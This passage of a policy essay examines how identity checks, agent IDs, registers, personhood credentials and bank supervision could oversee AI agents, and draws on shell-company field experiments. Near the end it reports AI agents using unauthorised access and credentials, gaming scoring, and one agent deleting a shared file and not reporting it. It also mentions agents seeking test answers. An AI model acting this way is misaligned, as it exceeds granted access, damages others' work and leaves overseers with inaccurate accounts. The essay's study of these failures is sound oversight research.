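|---|---|---|
| Traces an act to a person | Banks identify new customers; the SEC gives each filer a login | Finding money launderers and dishonest filers |
| Limits the size of an act | A business gives its bank a written payment limit | Protecting the business from theft and error |
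| Pauses an act until a human approves it | European customers approve payments on their phones | Preventing payment fraud |
| Stops the AI agent | A bank closes an account; a judge withdraws filing access | Ending misuse of one service |

Today's rules are best at tracing an AI agent's actions to its user. Know-your-customer rules already do this at banks, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out. This deters a user who has something to lose, but it does nothing about an agent that has no user.

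Spending limits are easy to get around if they apply to each agent separately. If a payment company lets every AI agent spend $2,000 a day, someone who runs 500 agents can spend $1 million a day. To prevent this, the company has to know which agents belong to the same person, and a limit on a single account isn't designed to track that.

Pausing an agent's action for approval protects other people only if someone other than the agent's user approves it. European banks ask the account holder to approve a payment, which protects her from her own agent's mistakes. But if she is committing fraud, she will approve the payment.

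No existing check was meant to stop an AI agent altogether. A bank that cuts off an agent cannot make other banks do the same, and it may not know that the agent has moved to one of them.

### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs that would make an AI agent recognisable from one service to the next. Each ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one chat session or one running copy of an agent for one user. The ID contains a unique string and can link to information such as safety tests, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, published a few months earlier, had proposed a similar "agent card".

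The ID is useful only if the bank can trust it. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach somebody else's to his own agent. Chan and his co-authors think existing technology could deal with all three, using encrypted connections, digital signatures, and methods that bind an ID to a particular piece of output.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose AI agent runs telephone scams through several sub-agents, each hosted by a different company. The telephone company records the ID behind each call. When victims complain, the police trace the sub-agents to the original agent and then, perhaps with a warrant, to the user. They concede that the police might identify the user anyway by asking internet providers who used which address, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose hosts that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company requires an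 ID.

The paper recommends only limited experiments. It suggests requiring IDs where an AI agent can do the most harm, such as when making large payments or contacting people. Elsewhere, services should still admit agents without IDs, though perhaps with lower limits on what they can do.

The main drawback of IDs is the risk to privacy. Even if an ID does not name the user, the times and places of the agent's activity may reveal the user's identity. The host may also keep a database that connects IDs to accounts, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues would show each party only the information it needs, and they think that perhaps only government authorities should see the user's identity. They also warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker could use a stolen one to incriminate an innocent person.

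People who run AI agents on their own computers have no host to issue the agents IDs, so a strict ID requirement could lock them out. The proposed solution is a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would keep access open but do little to help trace who runs an agent, if it worked like Let's Encrypt, which checks only that an applicant controls a website. Users might also lend their IDs to others, much as adults buy alcohol for teenagers.

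Chan and colleagues (2025) go further towards identifying the person behind an agent. Under "identity binding", a trusted company or public body verifies a person's identity and links it to the agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Strangers can see the plate, but only authorised parties can look up the name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even the threat of exposure could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that identity binding may not suit every use.

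The same paper proposes tools for pausing and stopping AI agents. An "oversight layer" detects actions that need attention and lets a person reject them. An "agent channel" is a separate entrance for AI agents, which a bank could close during an attack without disrupting service for its human customers. Closing it stops only the agents that use it, and an agent with Maria's password could log in through the ordinary website instead. Banks could encourage agents to use the channel by making it faster and more reliable, but that incentive weakens as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

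Certificates that vouch for an agent's safety could be unreliable, as TRUSTe's certificates for websites' privacy practices were. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, and that the company often hadn't done the checks it claimed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November update that it was too early to know whether identity schemes for AI agents would work at scale.

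### Registers

A register would make the ID a condition of doing business. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares such a register to company registration. Someone with a claim against a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the public record lists where to deliver the legal papers. A register of AI agents could give the flour mill the same information if it wanted to sue over an order.

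Hadfield would also require whoever deals with an AI agent to check that its registration is valid, as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. The government could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law or whose training fell short of legal standards. After that, nobody could lawfully deal with the agent, so revocation would act as an "off-switch". This is the only proposal here that directly aims to stop an agent across many institutions at once.

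Getting this power wrong could also do considerable harm. If one registration covered every copy of a popular AI agent, a mistaken revocation could leave thousands of small businesses unable to pay their bills. Registering each copy separately would avoid that, but someone could then replace a banned copy in seconds. Hadfield and colleagues want any ID system to keep track of agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they last for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, something no company register has had to do.

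Listing someone in the register doesn't settle who pays for harm an agent causes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers making a registered human or company accountable for everything an agent does, but objects that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. This is a good argument against automatic liability but a weaker one against the register, because a victim who knows whom to sue is better off than one who doesn't, even if she might lose.

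Other writers propose rewarding users for registering. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three tiers modelled on corporate law. The first gives an AI agent only an identifier. The second also records attributes which, according to Blycha and colleagues, include the agent's function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use. In exchange, the deployer gets legal protections. Werbach would offer limited liability as an incentive but let courts set it aside, as they sometimes do with companies. The danger is that users register mainly to avoid paying for the harm their agents do.

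*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents trade through "A-corps", which are companies that humans own and AI agents run. An agent taking economically significant actions would have to present its A-corp's credentials, and businesses would have to verify them. People shopping for themselves would face no new checks. The seller would see a valid credential but not the owner's name, though a court could order its disclosure. Businesses that failed to verify credentials might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Hadfield and colleagues report that in August 2026 Argentina's Congress was considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies of this kind, and that Delaware had introduced a similar proposal in July.

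The European Union already has a register for certain high-risk AI systems. Blycha and colleagues note that the register probably leaves out most AI agents and doesn't link an agent's conduct to its entry.

Hadfield and colleagues also describe a version that needs no new law, designed by participants at an August workshop. A private registry verifies the responsible person and gives the AI agent a pseudonymous identifier. A bank could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as the user's name or what the agent is allowed to do. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process.

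This approach protects privacy better and is much easier to start. But it gives up the ability to stop an agent by revoking its identifier, because revocation achieves little if the bank is free to ignore it. In her own paper, Hadfield argues that private registers can't govern dealings with parties that never joined them, and that those dealings need a public register.

The workshop article also considers limits on the transactions AI agents may make and procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents, because such agents could accumulate wealth faster than regulators could react. It says strict limits might push agents towards cryptocurrency, where there is often no identity check and no way to reverse a payment. It suggests that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it. That may restrain ordinary agents, but a criminal can train the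 refusal out of a model he runs himself.

### Credentials that prove a person exists

Someone who wants to stay anonymous could instead prove only that she is human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a credential with two essential properties. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even if they share their records.

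Suppose a state offers the credential to everyone with a tax number. Maria collects hers and keeps it on her phone. When she joins an online forum, the phone produces a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without showing which one. The forum can give her one account and, if she breaks its rules, keep her from coming back under another name. The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024.

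This would fix the problem of the user with 500 AI agents, since the payment company could apply its $2,000 limit to each credential. It wouldn't show that Maria was at the keyboard, because she could let her agent use the credential. If someone used the account to send threats or launder money, the police couldn't get a name from the issuer, because the issuer doesn't know which credential the account holder used. A bank that must identify its customers would still need Maria's passport.

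A person without a tax number would get no credential from the state in this example. Adler and colleagues list fair access among the problems designers must manage, along with free expression, the power of issuers and services, and resistance to attack. They favour several issuers that rely on different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics or the word of people who know the applicant. That would help people without papers and leave no single issuer in control. But one person might then get a credential from each issuer, so with five issuers the $2,000 limit could become $10,000.

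The paper argues for accepting these difficulties because the alternative may be worse. If AI-driven deception overwhelms the internet, institutions may start demanding legal names for everything.

### Checks on cloud customers

Computing power is the one resource an AI agent can't do without. A bank can stop an agent's payments, but the company that owns the computers it runs on can switch off the agent itself, though another copy could start elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues list renting AI chips among the activities that might require an agent to supply more than its ID.

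In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies run customer identification programs for foreign customers, much like those at banks. The companies would collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and report certain large AI training projects.

A narrower rule followed in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need an export licence if a data centre uses them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping the chips.

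A data centre therefore has to know who owns its customer, but it can comply without learning whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. Even a universal check would often identify only the agent's provider, not its user. Maria's agent runs on computers that its provider rents, so the cloud company's customer is the provider. Knowing the provider is enough to get a dangerous agent switched off, and the provider can probably identify Maria from her account.

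Requiring identity documents for every small rental of computing power would burden students and researchers, and would exclude some people who have no documents. Checking only rentals above a certain size would spare most of them, since training a large model takes far more computing power than hosting a website. But running an agent that pays invoices also takes little computing power, so a threshold high enough to protect privacy would miss most AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that governments could extend know-your-customer rules across the whole economy effectively or uniformly.

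### The Comptroller's framework

American bank supervisors have begun to look at how banks themselves use AI agents. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) defines this as the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

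The framework has six pillars:

- **Purpose:** what the AI system may do.
- **Risk:** what happens if its output or action is wrong.
- **Control:** what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- **Resilience:** how the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures while it keeps running.
- **Assurance:** what evidence shows that the controls still work.

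The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic rule-following program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The principle fits the oversight argument because it focuses on the point at which software gets access to money.

The supervisory framework described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes human approval from human monitoring. Approval ("human-in-the-loop") means someone reviews an action before it happens. Monitoring ("human-on-the-loop") means someone watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice between them may depend on how serious and reversible the action is, how independently the system works, and how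 many actions there are.

The more actions an AI agent takes, the more people are needed to approve each one. If a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a day and each takes a minute to approve, the bank needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. One or two people could monitor the payments instead, but some bad payments would go out before anyone reacted.

Most of this concerns AI that the bank itself uses, but outside agents like Maria's come up under resilience. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank's plans for detecting, containing and suspending AI agents may also cover "external SI agents that interact through bank channels". The firm lists this beside fallback processes, which suggests the concern is keeping the bank running rather than finding out whom an outside agent acts for.

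The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). It may still influence banks, because they typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). For example, an examiner could ask a bank how quickly it can suspend outside AI agents. A bank that can't tell these agents from its customers would have to learn to recognise them before it could suspend them.

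## How well do identity checks work, and where do they fail?

The argument for overseeing AI agents through identity checks depends on institutions carrying out those checks properly. Institutions have checked human customers for decades, but researchers who tested some institutions by posing as customers got mostly discouraging results.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business of its own. Most shell companies are legal, but a criminal can use one to hold a bank account without revealing who he is. Under FATF's rules, the authorities must therefore be able to find out who owns a company. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that form companies for clients ask for identification, because the police can't obtain a copy of a client's passport from a firm that never asked for it.

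*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes an experiment they ran around 2011 to find out whether firms that set up companies ask customers for identification. The three political scientists found 3,773 of these firms through web searches and sent 7,466 emails, covering 182 countries, in the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, lower his taxes and protect his privacy. He asked what it would cost and usually what identity documents he would need.

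In the basic version of the email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. In a second version, he lived in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions kept the consultant's basic profile but mentioned the international rules, raised the prospect of penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails' content.

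Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification, and 48% fell short of the international standard, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo ID. If non-replies count as compliance, a client had to approach about 12 firms to get one offer of an anonymous company. The researchers tested most of the American firms separately. Few replied, but 41.5% of those that did asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms asked for certified documents.

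Firms in tax havens were much better at checking identity than their reputation suggests. A client would have had to approach about 25 of them to find one that would set up an anonymous company, compared with 12 firms in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. The researchers concluded that rich countries could enforce the rules but were unwilling to, since poorer countries had managed it.

The table gives the results for the international sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

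| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Certified ID required | Weaker ID required | No ID required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless consultant | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| Mentions the rules | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Mentions penalties | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
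| Offers extra money | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |

An obvious corruption risk barely changed a client's chance of getting an anonymous company, while a terrorism risk cut it by more than a third. Telling firms about the rules did not help, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. In the American sample of *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure cut anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6%, but it also lowered compliance because more firms ignored the email.

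Two of the paper's more pessimistic conclusions are weaker than they sound. The paper emphasizes that firms were less likely to demand certified documents from the corrupt-looking client than from the harmless consultant, but most of that difference comes from firms that didn't reply. Among those that did, 34% demanded certified documents from the consultant and 33% from the corrupt-looking client. The paper also concludes that many firms can be bribed. Offering extra money did reduce demands for certified documents, but it did not make firms more likely to offer a company without any identification.

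It is hard to know why some firms did not reply. The researchers sent those firms a harmless follow-up, and more than 90% ignored that too, so most were not staying silent out of caution. But firms ignored the terrorism version more often, and because the versions were randomly assigned, caution is the only good explanation for the difference. The researchers also never bought a company in this experiment, so some firms might have asked for a passport later.

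*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports on 1,639 firms from the same project and also finds lower compliance in rich countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), reports on a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that drew an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The comparison is tentative because the two lists of firms differ, but it shows no sign that a decade of stricter rules had helped. Many of the new rules created public registers of company owners that did not verify entries. Britain's register, for example, listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven" before the country began checking directors' identities.

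### Asking for a bank account

Banks are supervised more closely than company-formation firms, so their identity checks might be better. For a later experiment, the same three researchers legally formed 12 companies in places including New Zealand, Pakistan and the British Virgin Islands. They asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for these companies. Before releasing the results, they surveyed 116 scholars, who predicted that banks would react strongly to risk (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*).

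*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks treated risky companies only slightly differently from safe ones, if at all. Greed is an unlikely explanation for this weak response to risk, because the banks were also indifferent to whether a company claimed a turnover of $500,000 or $30 million. The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed routines where the rules call for judgment. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made a similar complaint in 2019, calling banks' preventive measures a "tick-box process" with a "100% failure rate".

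*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's. Any representative's passport would have satisfied those requests. A bank that doesn't specify whose identification it needs could verify an employee of an AI agent's provider and never learn who the user is.

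The experiment tested how banks answer emails, not whether they would have opened the accounts. About 75% of the banks ignored even a harmless trial message, and a bank that replied casually might have checked carefully later. But when a British regulator examined banks' actual practice in 2011, it found that more than half had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

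### How much criminal money do the rules intercept?

The best-known estimate is that authorities intercept 0.1% of criminal money. Ronald Pol calculated it in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), and Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind it. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Earlier official estimates were higher. interest.co.nz cites 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol, for Europe, in 2016.

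Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, so all these percentages are based on a guess. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) cites the usual estimate of 2% to 5% of world GDP. In a $100 trillion world economy, that is $2 trillion to $5 trillion, of which $3 billion would be 0.06% to 0.15%. Pol acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated" in an abstract reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021).

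A more basic objection is that the percentage doesn't measure deterrence, since a criminal who gives up because he can't open an account leaves no money to intercept. It also leaves out cases where bank records help convict someone whose money has gone. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are more careful than Pol for this kind of reason. They find the system expensive and apparently "far from effective", but accept that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

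El Khoury, a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, notes that criminal money has grown roughly as fast as the world economy despite decades of controls. This makes it unlikely that the controls deter much crime, though criminal money might have grown faster than the economy without them. Governments probably do recover very little, as the 0.1% figure suggests, but that figure is probably a poor measure of how much crime the rules prevent.

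### Where checks on AI agents fail

Identity checks fail most plainly when an AI agent uses a genuine customer's login. Many banks struggle to recognise this, but none has given a rate. Of the 3,607 incidents in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, an online collection of complaints about AI agents, 237 involved unauthorised access and 49 involved misuse of credentials. These are unverified reports, largely from sites that programmers use, and an AI model sorted them into categories. They suggest that agents sometimes use access nobody meant them to have, but they don't show how often this happens.

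A person can also let an AI agent act under their name, so that the institution verifies a real person who has little to do with what the agent does next. People already do this for other people. Europol announced in December 2023 that a single international operation had identified 10,759 "money mules", people who move criminal money through their own accounts, sometimes without realising it. In the shell-company experiment, one American firm told the supposed charity consultant that he would need a local person to put their name on the company and open its accounts. The firm said this would cost at least $5,000 a month, which a profitable fraudster could afford even if a petty one could not.

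When a resource is available through one channel without checks, the quality of checks elsewhere hardly matters. The shell-company experiment measured this better than any study of AI. If each firm independently has an 8.4% chance of offering an anonymous company, as in the international sample, a client who approaches 12 firms has about a 65% chance of at least one offer, and a client who approaches 50 has about a 99% chance. Writing 50 emails takes a person an afternoon and an AI agent almost no time, so a rule that most firms follow may restrain AI agents less than it restrains people.

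People who have to approve each action may not read what they approve. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of phone users paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of the 308 people in their survey could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. People also seem to require approval less often as they gain experience with AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of its coding tool let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, so some had switched from approving actions to watching them.

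People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. Users are more likely to read an institution's approval requests if it sends them rarely and says plainly what could go wrong. None of these studies covers payments by AI agents, where users may read more carefully because their own money is at stake.

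In the last kind of failure, the AI agent is properly authorised but does the wrong thing. Identity checks can't detect this, because everyone is who they claim to be. The best measurements come from the security company Gray Swan, which in December 2026 began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

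| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The GPT and Gemini 4 figures are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The scenarios do not reproduce a bank's systems, so 0.8% is not the chance that Maria's agent will misdirect a payment. But the models differ so much that a bank could learn more about the risk from which model runs an agent than from the user's passport. The attack on Hugging Face began without anyone being impersonated. InternetUA describes it as another case of such cheating, because OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test.

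The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in April 2025 that models struggled to pass identity checks unaided, but that result is now too old to rely on.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A check can also fail by stopping legitimate users. Suppose a bank sees 1,000,000 AI agent sessions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are illegitimate. Its check catches 99% of the illegitimate sessions, or 990, and wrongly stops 1% of the legitimate ones, or 9,990.

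| | Illegitimate sessions | Legitimate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 990 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the 10,980 sessions that the bank stops are illegitimate. The check is very accurate by most standards, but legitimate sessions are so much more common that the 1% of them stopped by mistake outnumber the illegitimate sessions it catches. Employees would need 915 hours to review all the stopped sessions at five minutes each.

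Catching more impostors would barely change the share of stopped sessions that are illegitimate. A check that caught 99.9% of them would stop nine more. Reducing wrongful stops from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to about half. The original check would do the same if the bank used it only where 1% of sessions were illegitimate, perhaps for first payments to new payees. The bank could also run a second check on the stopped sessions. If that check were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 91% of the sessions that failed both would be illegitimate. The errors would be related if both checks depended on Maria's phone.

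How the 9,990 are handled also matters, because asking their users to tap a prompt on their phones is a small nuisance, but freezing their accounts could leave a bakery unable to pay its staff.

This calculation counts every authorised session as legitimate, whatever the AI agent does in it. If agents misbehaved in 0.08% of those sessions, a tenth of the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, about 800 sessions would go wrong, compared with the 10 impostors that got past the check. The bank would then gain more from limiting what agents can do than from making its identity check stricter.

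### Is a leaky check worth having?

Defenders of identity checks reply that even a check some people get past can make wrongdoing harder and leave records for investigators.

The shell-company experiment partly supports the first claim. A client who looked like a terrorism risk had to approach about 18 firms to get an anonymous company, compared with 11 or 12 for the harmless consultant. In several places, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no firm in the experiment offered one, so checks can work well where governments regulate the firms that make them. Findley, Gullo and colleagues also compared countries' written rules in 2010 with how their firms behaved. Firms complied more in countries with stricter rules. The rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance, although the paper calls the relationship relatively strong.

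But the experiment measured effort by the number of emails, and AI agents can send emails with almost no effort. A check will slow an agent down only if it demands something that remains scarce, such as a visit to a branch, a large deposit, or a person willing to risk prosecution. Honest customers also bear the cost of checks. Pol estimates that businesses spend about $100 on compliance for every $1 that the authorities intercept.

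Evidence for the value of records is better, though it comes from the agencies that use them. IRS criminal investigators have reported that more than four in five of the cases they recommended for prosecution involved someone who already appeared in a report filed under the money-laundering rules. This doesn't prove that the reports led to the cases. American businesses file more than 20 million such reports a year, many of them routine notices of large cash transactions, so many suspects would appear in one anyway. Still, having a name to start from helps an investigator.

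The usefulness of a record of an AI agent's actions depends on whom it identifies. If a thief's agent used Maria's login, the bank's records identify Maria, who then has to explain that she was a victim. If somebody let his name be used, the police at least have a person to question. If the agent was properly authorised but did the wrong thing, the records identify its user and probably its provider, who can correct the fault. If the agent used a channel without checks, there is nothing to trace. One company-formation firm told researchers that, for its clients, "no information is taken, so none can be given."
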